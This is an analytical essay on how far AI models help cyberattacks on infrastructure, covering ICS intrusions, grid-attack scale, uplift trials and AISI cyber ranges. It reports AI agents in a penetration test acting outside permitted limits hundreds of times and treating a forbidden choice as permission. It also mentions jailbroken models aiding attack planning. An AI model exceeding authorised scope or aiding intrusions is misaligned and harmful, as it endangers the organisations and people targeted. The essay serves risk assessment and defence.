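Dragos calls the result a "viable access pathway", which overstates it, because a decent password blocked the route. Dragos also judges that the models gave the intruder no new abilities against industrial equipment, and it does not currently see AI attacking and disrupting infrastructure on its own in real intrusions. But the models did make OT more visible to someone who was already inside the office network and wouldn't otherwise have known what they were looking at. They did this within hours, while mapping a network by hand normally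 takes considerably longer.

Dragos describes what attackers have done, and Booz Allen describes what models can do in a laboratory, so the two don't contradict each other. The gap may just be the time it takes attackers to catch up, or it may reflect the difference between a laboratory and a utility whose passwords are hard to guess, and one intrusion isn't enough evidence to tell which.

### AI-generated tools aimed at American controllers

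In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described activity closer to the machinery. Their *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* warns that unnamed attackers are using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. The scripts are disguised as monitoring tools and can read from a controller and write to it. The attackers have concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

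The agencies report no damage from this activity, though they write, "This is not a theoretical risk." They assess that it is probably long-running reconnaissance, in which the attackers refine their techniques against particular controllers and learn about the plants to prepare for later disruption. The attackers are therefore well past a written plan, but they have either not yet tried to cause a physical effect or not yet succeeded.

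The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such tools require. They don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or compare these attackers with others who work without it. They may have good reasons for the attribution that they can't publish, but it is weaker than the one at Monterrey, where investigators had the intruder's own materials.

Much of the advice to operators, such as installing updates, strengthening access controls and taking controllers off the public internet, would be the same if no AI were involved. Help Net Security describes a second group, which US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran. It has been attacking controllers in American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group needed no exploit, because the controllers were exposed and accepted the connection. In some cases it altered the data on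 operators' screens.

The table shows how far each case got.

| Case | Correct? | Specific to the target? | Did anyone execute it? | Did it have the intended physical effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's bomb and grid plans | Experts thought so | Yes, they named real places | No | Not tested |
| Frenos' written plans | On paper, by an unclear standard | Partly, since researchers supplied the target information | No | Not tested |
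| Booz Allen's laboratory | Yes | Yes, to the laboratory | Yes, agents did | Equipment moved, but in a laboratory |
| Forescout's exploit | Yes, after several failures | Yes, to one controller | Yes, with an expert's help | No, the last attempt destroyed the controller |
| Monterrey | The techniques were sound | Yes | Yes, as far as the industrial server | No |
| Scripts for Siemens controllers | Apparently | Yes, to a family of controllers | Yes, for reconnaissance | None reported |

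### Why attackers need to understand the process

No case in the table ends with an attacker causing the intended physical effect at a working plant. Attackers have caused such effects without AI, and those attacks give some idea of what is required.

In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off part of Ukraine's electricity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes it to a Russian military unit and reports that over 200,000 people lost power for several hours. The attackers had spent months inside the networks of regional electricity companies before they switched off substations remotely. They understood the grid well enough to turn it off, but most of the equipment that carried the power still worked, so the blackout lasted only until staff could reach the substations and switch the power back on by hand.

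In an attack on an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system, which destroyed the compressors. The attack is one of roughly forty incidents in the security company Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026, which Help Net Security summarises. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but this intruder also knew which settings the compressors would not survive, and that requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering.

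The same review covers ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its makers apparently wanted it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. According to the security firm Darktrace, a bug in the code that checks for the right target makes the malware delete itself. The part that should have changed the chlorine only adds text to a settings file. Only the component that spreads the malware between computers works.

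A sabotage program called fast16 is an extreme case. Its core parts date from 2005, but researchers have only now uncovered it. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. One of its triggers responds only to conditions that occur inside a nuclear weapon, so its makers must have known a lot about weapon design.

A lack of process knowledge stops attackers only after they have solved the computing problems. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that this knowledge is the only difference between the destroyed compressors and the malware that deleted itself. ZionSiphon fails first because of an ordinary programming error, of a kind that AI models are good at finding. If its developers had used a model to check their code, the malware might have reached the unfinished part, and only then would their ignorance of water treatment have stopped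 it. At Monterrey, the obstacle was a password. AI is making the computing problems easier, so we should expect more attackers to get far enough that a lack of process knowledge is what stops them.

At Monterrey, Claude recognised an industrial server and explained why it mattered. Help Net Security treats the scarcity of that kind of knowledge as the reason such attacks have been rare, but working out which sequence of pump commands would burst a main takes much more knowledge than recognising which server leads to the pumps. A capable model has presumably learned much of the general engineering from textbooks. The details of a particular plant, such as its pipe diameters, safety limits and manual overrides, are in documents on the plant's own network or known to its staff. An intruder who stole the documents could ask a model to interpret them, but none of the cases above shows how well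 that would work. Kaspersky's researchers expect that attackers will eventually gain such knowledge from the industrial problems that companies now put to public models, though they have not observed this.

For now, most attacks on machinery are rather poor. Kaspersky's researchers call many of them "timid, lazy, or clumsy". TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, of just 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. Some were presumably small. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes an incident in Taiwan that quarter that delayed four trains by 48 minutes.

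Probing is much more common than interference. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All attempts to write data, which would change how a machine behaves, came from a single computer.

### How large an attack on the grid would have to be

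When developers and governments discuss catastrophic cyberattacks, they usually mean something much larger than damage to one plant. GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, examines one such case in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* The paper estimates that an AI-enabled attack costing the US economy $100 billion would involve a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

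GovAI's estimate of $100 billion for a hundred million people without power for seven days comes to about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces around $240 per person per day, so the estimate implies losing a bit more than half of normal output wherever the power is off. That seems reasonable, since some work continues on generators and people can catch up on some of it later.

GovAI says this would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The Ukrainian blackout is consistent with that estimate. If 200,000 people lost power for six hours, that was 50,000 person-days, and 700 million person-days is 14,000 times as many.

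Other estimates put the cost per person higher. In a scenario that Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published in 2015, hackers leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power. Insurance Journal gives the cost as $243 billion, and over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Even the lower figure is about $2,600 for each person affected, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's case. The totals depend on how long the power stays off and on how many knock-on losses the estimate includes, such as closed ports and failed water pumps. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an earlier attempt to describe a $100 billion attack, built on the Lloyd's scenario, and its author called the conclusions tentative after a two-week research sprint. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, but by any of them an attacker would have to black out a large part of the country to cause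 this much damage.

GovAI looked at two ways to attack a power grid. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or could set off a cascading blackout, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single narrow technical step that blocks either attack. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate different kinds of work against dozens or hundreds of targets.

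Ukraine helps to explain why. Utilities repair damage, so an attacker who disables one substation causes a few hours of darkness. To cause a week-long outage, the attacker has to disable sites faster than crews can restore them, or damage so much equipment that there aren't enough spares. The sites differ, so each needs its own preparation, and all of it has to stay secret until the chosen day. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 50 utilities has an independent 5% chance of noticing the intruder beforehand and warning the others. The chance that none of them notices is about 8%. A 90% success rate per plan, like the best in Frenos' test, would not raise that chance.

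The Council on Foreign Relations considered a successful cyberattack on a power grid extremely difficult but not impossible. It thought hostile states were the main threat because an attacker would have to prepare for months, spend heavily and bring together specialists from many fields.

AI could loosen the constraint, since agents can work on many targets at once and don't get tired. GovAI still thinks the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed at that scenario. If a model could enable relatively unskilled people to coordinate an attack this large, it would probably pose worse dangers in other areas, and the developer should have acted on those already. The most capable states may be able to mount such an attack without AI. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, so it is unclear how much the risk would change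 if AI made the attack easier for them.

GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage may make more useful thresholds because they seem qualitatively easier to carry out. At the same rate per person, $10 billion corresponds to ten million people losing power for a week, which is still far beyond anything on record. But attackers would have fewer targets to coordinate, so a model could plausibly enable a group that couldn't have managed such an attack before. A developer who sets the threshold there is more likely to reach it before the damage is done.

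Some risk modellers and developers have used still lower levels of damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading state-level attacker cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses, while trying to avoid making retaliation certain. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI's 2025 framework defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Other developers have based their thresholds on the model's abilities. Magic's was a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. These thresholds are easier to test in a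 laboratory, but someone still has to work out how much real damage they correspond to, as GovAI did for the grid.

A threshold for a single event can also miss damage that accumulates across separate attacks. Several former US officials told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a series of smaller cyberattacks could be as dangerous as one enormous attack if they led to unprecedented losses of data or corporate shutdowns. The $100 billion attack is so hard because it requires coordination, and attacks that don't have to happen on the same day can need much less of it.

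## Uplift: how much a model adds to what a person could already do

How common such smaller attacks become depends partly on how many people can carry one out, and so on what AI adds to the abilities people already have. In its simplest form, this uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternatives)

If 30% of people complete a task with a model and 20% of similar people complete it with the best other tools, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

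Researchers often report a ratio instead, which here would be 1.5. The two measures can leave very different impressions. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% has quadrupled it, but 96 of every 100 novices still fail. To estimate how many more attacks would succeed if every attacker had the model, someone who knows how many succeed today can use the ratio, while someone who knows only how many people try needs the difference.

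### What to compare the model with

As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 2% chance of breaking into a network with no outside help, 20% with a search engine and free hacking tools, 30% with last year's model added to those, and 35% with a new model added instead. The new model's uplift is then 33 percentage points over no help, 15 over the search engine and free tools, and 5 over last year's model.

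The 33-point gain over working without a search engine matters little in practice, since anyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine. The 15-point gain over a search engine alone measures what AI has added in total. A developer deciding whether to release the new model will probably look at the 5-point gain over last year's model, because people would still have that model if the new one were withheld. But a developer who makes only that comparison can miss a large change. Six releases that each add 5 points raise the novice's chance by 30 points, even if no model looks much more dangerous than the one before.

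Attackers without a model can also use tools that other people have made. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes the "script kiddies", who understood little about computers and attacked with tools that others had written. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, most cybercrime already relies on automated tools and ready-made components. A criminal who can get a working attack gains little from a model that explains how to write one. Presumably nobody sells a ready-made attack on the gates of one particular dam, so a model could add more there.

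### Speed, scale and persistence

Attackers can gain from a model even if their chance of success stays the same. They may work faster, which matters when a utility is about to install a software update or when its security staff may notice the intrusion. They may attack more targets, since one person can run many agents at once. Or they may keep going longer, since a novice who would have given up at the first error message can paste it into a chatbot and try again.

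A study that records only who finished can miss changes in persistence, because it counts someone who quit after ten minutes the same as someone who nearly succeeded. Scale is even harder to study with volunteers, since a typical experiment gives each person one set of tasks. An experiment can therefore show no uplift in success even when the model has changed something else that matters to a defender, such as persistence or scale.

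### Novices and experts

Uplift to novices increases the number of people who can attack at all, while uplift to experts increases what the most capable attackers can do. Expert uplift may matter more at a dam or a power station, because experts start much closer to causing damage. A single task rarely measures both kinds of uplift well. On an easier task, experts who already succeed 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, although they may finish far sooner. On a very hard task, novices may gain nothing because they fail even with help.

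In June 2023, researchers compared how well ChatGPT and search engines helped people of differing skill. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) reports that the chatbot helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but that they were poorly equipped to recognize its false or misleading answers.

AI also appeared to help skilled users more in a later hacking contest. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a great deal and less-skilled teams did worse with AI. But nobody assigned the teams at random, so the weak teams that used agents may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Lawfare similarly reports that open-weight models speed up attack work for experts, though attackers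 can't simply ask the models to run a whole campaign.

### RAND's randomised trial

Random assignment removes most of that problem, and the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half had access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

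The challenges were capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking exercises in which reaching a defined goal proves success. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each covering a full operation, and sorted participants into skill tiers to see who gained most.

The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant in any tier. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

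Both groups scored close to zero on the harder chains, so those results reveal little about which group gains more from AI. They do show that the chatbots of 2025 didn't give these participants enough help to carry out the harder operations. This matters because RAND had recruited the sort of people developers worry about, who have less skill than an expert attacker.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave the novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, but did not improve their work equally at every later step. This pattern is the trial's clearest sign of persistence, and RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who are harder to discourage.

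RAND also measured speed, but only among participants who completed a challenge. Novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. The novice figure would understate the true gain if AI helped slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, because their long times would raise the AI group's average. It would overstate the gain if AI mainly helped people who were already quick.

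Safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, or about one in five people in the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial thus measured the uplift from models whose safeguards were partly working. A jailbroken model like the one that wrote the dam plan would presumably have helped participants more. The University of Edinburgh also found that the major chatbots' safeguards were significantly reducing harm by cybercriminals, though some criminals were beginning to manipulate the chatbots' answers.

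### How an 18-point difference can fail to be significant

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Even an 18-point difference may be due to chance in a small group, where it can represent only a handful of people.

As an illustration, if half of RAND's participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 12 finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it, the completion rates would be 31% and 49%. The 18-point difference would then come from seven more people finishing with AI.

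The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary from one repetition of the trial to the next, is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 39 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 39) ≈ 0.109

or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so it runs from −3 to +39 points. It includes zero, and the difference isn't significant. If AI made no difference at all, a gap of this size in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in ten.

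The interval also includes an uplift of 39 points, which would be alarming. "No significant uplift" therefore means that the trial was too small to distinguish a small effect from a large one. RAND would have needed about 115 novices in each group, three times as many as in the example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points at these completion rates.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but the 13-point difference combines the errors in both figures. With 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way.

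A biology trial of similar size also could hardly have detected anything but an enormous effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the steps for producing a virus. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

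Growing cells was easier. In the model group 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 64 in each group, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference of 17 points that was almost the same as RAND's. Hong and colleagues had larger groups than those in the example and used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and is easier to pass. Leaving out people who didn't attend regularly can bias the analysis if the model affects who stays, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12.

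The biology trial also supports RAND's idea of onboarding. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, even though it did no better at finishing the core sequence.

Written tasks can produce very different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes one in which 57 novices answered biology problems at a computer. Access to models made them 4.16 times as accurate. As with Frenos' attack plans, succeeding on paper was much easier than succeeding with equipment.

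### An agent takes the same challenges

RAND later gave the same challenges to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, using Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting its models run commands and write programs on a computer. It published the results in June 2026 in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues).

The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. People in the original trial had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved them. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and did little else beyond dealing with frozen processes.

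The figures probably look slightly better than they should, because in at least one run Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. A real attacker might be just as lucky, since organisations don't always clean up properly after an intrusion, but the head start makes the total cost a little harder to interpret.

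The systems also had no active defenders, unlike the network in the CISA exercise. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tasks may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models, and they want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond.

### Was it the model or the agent?

RAND's later study used newer models and had them carry out tasks as agents instead of giving them to people as chatbots. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would have to run the older models as agents and give people the newer models as chatbots.

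Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten laboratory challenges modelled on serious flaws in real company systems. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were generally very proficient when testers directed them to a specific task. RAND's participants had also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had little success on the harder chains. The two studies used different challenges, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the 2025 models already had much of the ability and that people had trouble using it through a chat window.

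That is a reasonable expectation because a novice using a chatbot has to describe the situation, copy out a command, run it, notice what went wrong and report back, and can fail at any of those steps. An agent takes over all of them. DFRLab found in 2023 that novices couldn't tell when a chatbot's code was wrong. An agent eases that problem because it runs the code, reads the error and tries something else.

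Trial and error works best on systems where mistakes do little damage. When Forescout let Claude experiment on an industrial controller, one mistake destroyed it. An intruder who has only one dam to practise on can't learn in the same way.

### When the user only starts the agent

The uplift formula still applies when the agent does everything. If a novice would almost certainly fail without the agent and almost certainly succeed with it, the uplift is close to the maximum of 100 percentage points.

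But we can no longer learn much about people from the number. RAND needed 157 participants for its first study because the results depended on who was using the chatbot. If anyone can start a successful attack with two sentences, novices and technical users will get the same result, and researchers can learn as much by testing the agent alone. "Uplift" suggests that the model helps someone do something. For RAND's retest, it would be more natural to say that the agent had the capability and that anyone who could install it had access.

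The user still supplies the intention, chooses the target, and has to deal with the consequences. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes someone who breached 14 companies while the agents did the laborious work. The hacker also left serious gaps in the work, as a novice might. The case has no control group, so we can't tell how many of those companies the same person could have breached with ready-made tools, or how many other novices tried this and failed.

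In Anthropic's dataset, the least-skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Security teams used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker, but that now looks unreliable. These counts don't measure how well the techniques worked, so they are better evidence that novices can attempt what experts do than that they succeed as often.

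Press coverage has gone further, with Otto (2026) writing in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. The operations behind that claim include an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and exploit production by a group of Chinese undergraduates. They show small groups doing ambitious things with AI, but to measure how much AI helped, investigators would need to know what the same people could do without it. Undergraduates who set out to produce exploits may already have been fairly good at it.

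### A trial with penetration testers

In November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues in China published *Beyond Automation*, an experiment in which people worked with agents on a more open-ended task. They recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. In each pair, they randomly chose one person to work with an agent, while the other could not use any language model. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which they chose partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised tests.

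Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, within limits the researchers set. Only the outer zone was directly reachable from outside, so participants had to break into something there and find a way onward to the internal networks. Participants reported the weaknesses they found, and experts checked each report against the evidence and scored it by severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, with the same time and limits.

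| Result | People with the agent (20) | People without AI (20) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Severity score | 65.95 on average | 26.75 on average | 76 |
| Made a finding on an internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted limits | 15 | 2 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the limits | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score. If the agent made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur in about one experiment in 2,500. Yu and colleagues got a much clearer result from 40 people than RAND got from 157, partly because the effect was larger. It also helped that they matched participants, which removed some of the differences in experience, and counted findings, which captured partial success that a pass-or-fail measure would have missed.

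The people with agents also made findings on more than twice as many machines and other assets, an average of 5.70 against 2.55. Almost all of that gap arose because more of them reached the internal networks. People who got in covered about eight assets each, with or without AI. The three who got in without AI were probably among the best in their group, yet the 13 who got in with agents did about as well.

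That is an uplift of 50 percentage points in reaching the internal networks, among people who had some skill of their own to contribute. The highest score in the experiment, 158, still went to someone working without AI. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with an agent found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

The agents made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who got inside with an agent, 12 entered through the same application. Securing that application might have stopped most of them, at least for a while. If many attackers rely on the same model, utilities may be able to learn which routes it tends to take by running it against their own networks first.

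The extra speed came with 505 actions outside the permitted limits. Four people accounted for 87% of them, but 11 of the other 16 people with agents had at least one. In one case, an agent found a network that wasn't on the permitted list and began testing it without asking. In another, an agent listed a forbidden network among several options, and when the participant chose it, the agent treated that choice as permission.

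An agent that exceeds its authorised limits is less of a problem for a criminal, who has no authorisation anyway, though careless probing makes someone more likely to notice the intrusion. The risk is more serious for a utility that uses an agent to test its own defences, because the forbidden network may be the one that contains the controllers. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits with technical controls on the network, since neither written instructions nor human supervision was enough.

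### Why the agent failed alone

The solo run seems to contradict RAND's retest. An agent that costs a few dollars solved all of RAND's challenges, yet the agent in the solo run spent eight hours on a test network without gaining a foothold on any internal machine.

The most likely explanation is the difference in the tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent is given a goal and gets confirmation when it succeeds. In the penetration test, the agent had to decide which of many weaknesses was worth more time. It kept working on one application in the outer zone, where it made many valid findings that gave it no further access. One participant's agent started on the same application. When progress stalled, the participant moved it to the application that most of the others used to get in, and the agent then reached the internal network.

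Wiz Research and Irregular similarly found that agents did worse and cost more when testers gave them less direction. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Gray Swan compared agents with ten professional testers on Stanford University's computer science network, and also warned that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in the real world.

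RAND also used different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a person stepped in when a process froze. A stronger model than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might have abandoned the unproductive application without being told. Booz Allen's agents, working toward set objectives, crossed from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in minutes.

The agent was also tested alone only once. Seven of the 20 people who had its help failed to get inside too. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as those people, it would fail about one run in three, so one failure is weak evidence that it needed a person.

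The records of how people worked with their agents are better evidence. The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times, or once every eight or nine minutes each, and in nearly half of them they told the agent what to do next. An experienced person sometimes had to keep the agent from giving up. In one session, the agent concluded that it had exhausted the available routes, but it found another after the participant told it to look more widely. A different participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. In RAND's first trial, by contrast, AI seems to have kept novices from giving up.

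Yu and colleagues found much the same when they surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Sixty of them mostly give an agent a goal and leave it to plan and carry out the steps, and 46 of those 60 said they still had to intervene.

An intruder at a real dam would have a definite goal, such as opening a gate, but nothing on the office network would confirm that a particular server would help them reach it. In that respect the attack would be more like the penetration test than RAND's challenges, so someone who could recognise a dead end would still have an advantage over someone who could only start the agent.

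## Autonomous capability: what simulated networks show

Researchers measure autonomous capability by giving a model a goal and some tools, then seeing how far it gets when nobody intervenes or points out its dead ends.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in chat and then with capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert). Each model attempts the tasks several times, and AISI reports its average success rate per tier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner tasks, and that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

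### Time horizons

Success rates in a tier stop being informative once models succeed at nearly everything in it. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning the model should have an 80% chance of success on tasks like AISI's that take an expert that long.

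AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so researchers can fit a falling curve to the results and read off the length at which it crosses 80%. A common choice of curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the expert's time, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls. Setting P to 0.8 gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. For an attacker who can try again after a failure, the 50% figure may be the more relevant one.

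AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cap keeps results comparable over the years, but it also cuts off attempts that might have succeeded and that an attacker would have no reason to stop. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it found that models would probably still improve with more. AISI also connects the models to their tools with fairly simple software. The 2.5 million token cap and the simple software both make the horizons too short, especially for recent models, which gain the most from a larger budget.

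In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for general software work.

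Two models in the spring of 2026 then did much better than the trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview the following April. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the cap. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, in which case the jump was somewhat smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the cap.

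AISI couldn't tell whether these two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were also almost too easy to measure the strongest models. If a model almost never fails, researchers can't find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and without the cap AISI can no longer calculate horizons at all. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and it has timed few people on the six longest. AISI needed harder tests to learn more about the strongest models.

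### From single tasks to whole networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or model attempts a multi-step attack. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI started building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic and rarely represented defenders' monitoring. AISI has published results for three ranges.

| Range | What the model attacks | Did AISI plant a route? | Complete solutions |
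|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a later version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with simulated industrial controls | Yes | Mythos Preview: none at first, then 3 of 10 with the later version |
| Zero Energy | A better-protected company network | No | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

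The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In an attack this long, small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones, but the calculation helps explain how a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing regularly without becoming much better at any single step.

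AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved further along in the model's development. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, which could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which the older one had not. A developer or government that tests one checkpoint can therefore be wrong about the next, even though both have the same name.

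Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to an attack on a dam, because it includes industrial controls. When Mythos Preview first failed there, AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. The newer checkpoint's three solutions show that a model can sometimes get through both parts without help. They are weaker evidence that a model could do the same at a working plant, where a wrong command can destroy the controller, as it did in Forescout's test, and where operators may intervene.

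Neither range had active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off security alerts. Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so solving them shows that a model can exploit that access but not that it can gain it.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the security architecture. The company's corporate, management and research divisions have separate systems for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each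 computer looks for malicious activity.

The most important change was that AISI planted no route on Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. On the earlier ranges, a model could succeed by finding a weakness that AISI had put there and knew to be usable.

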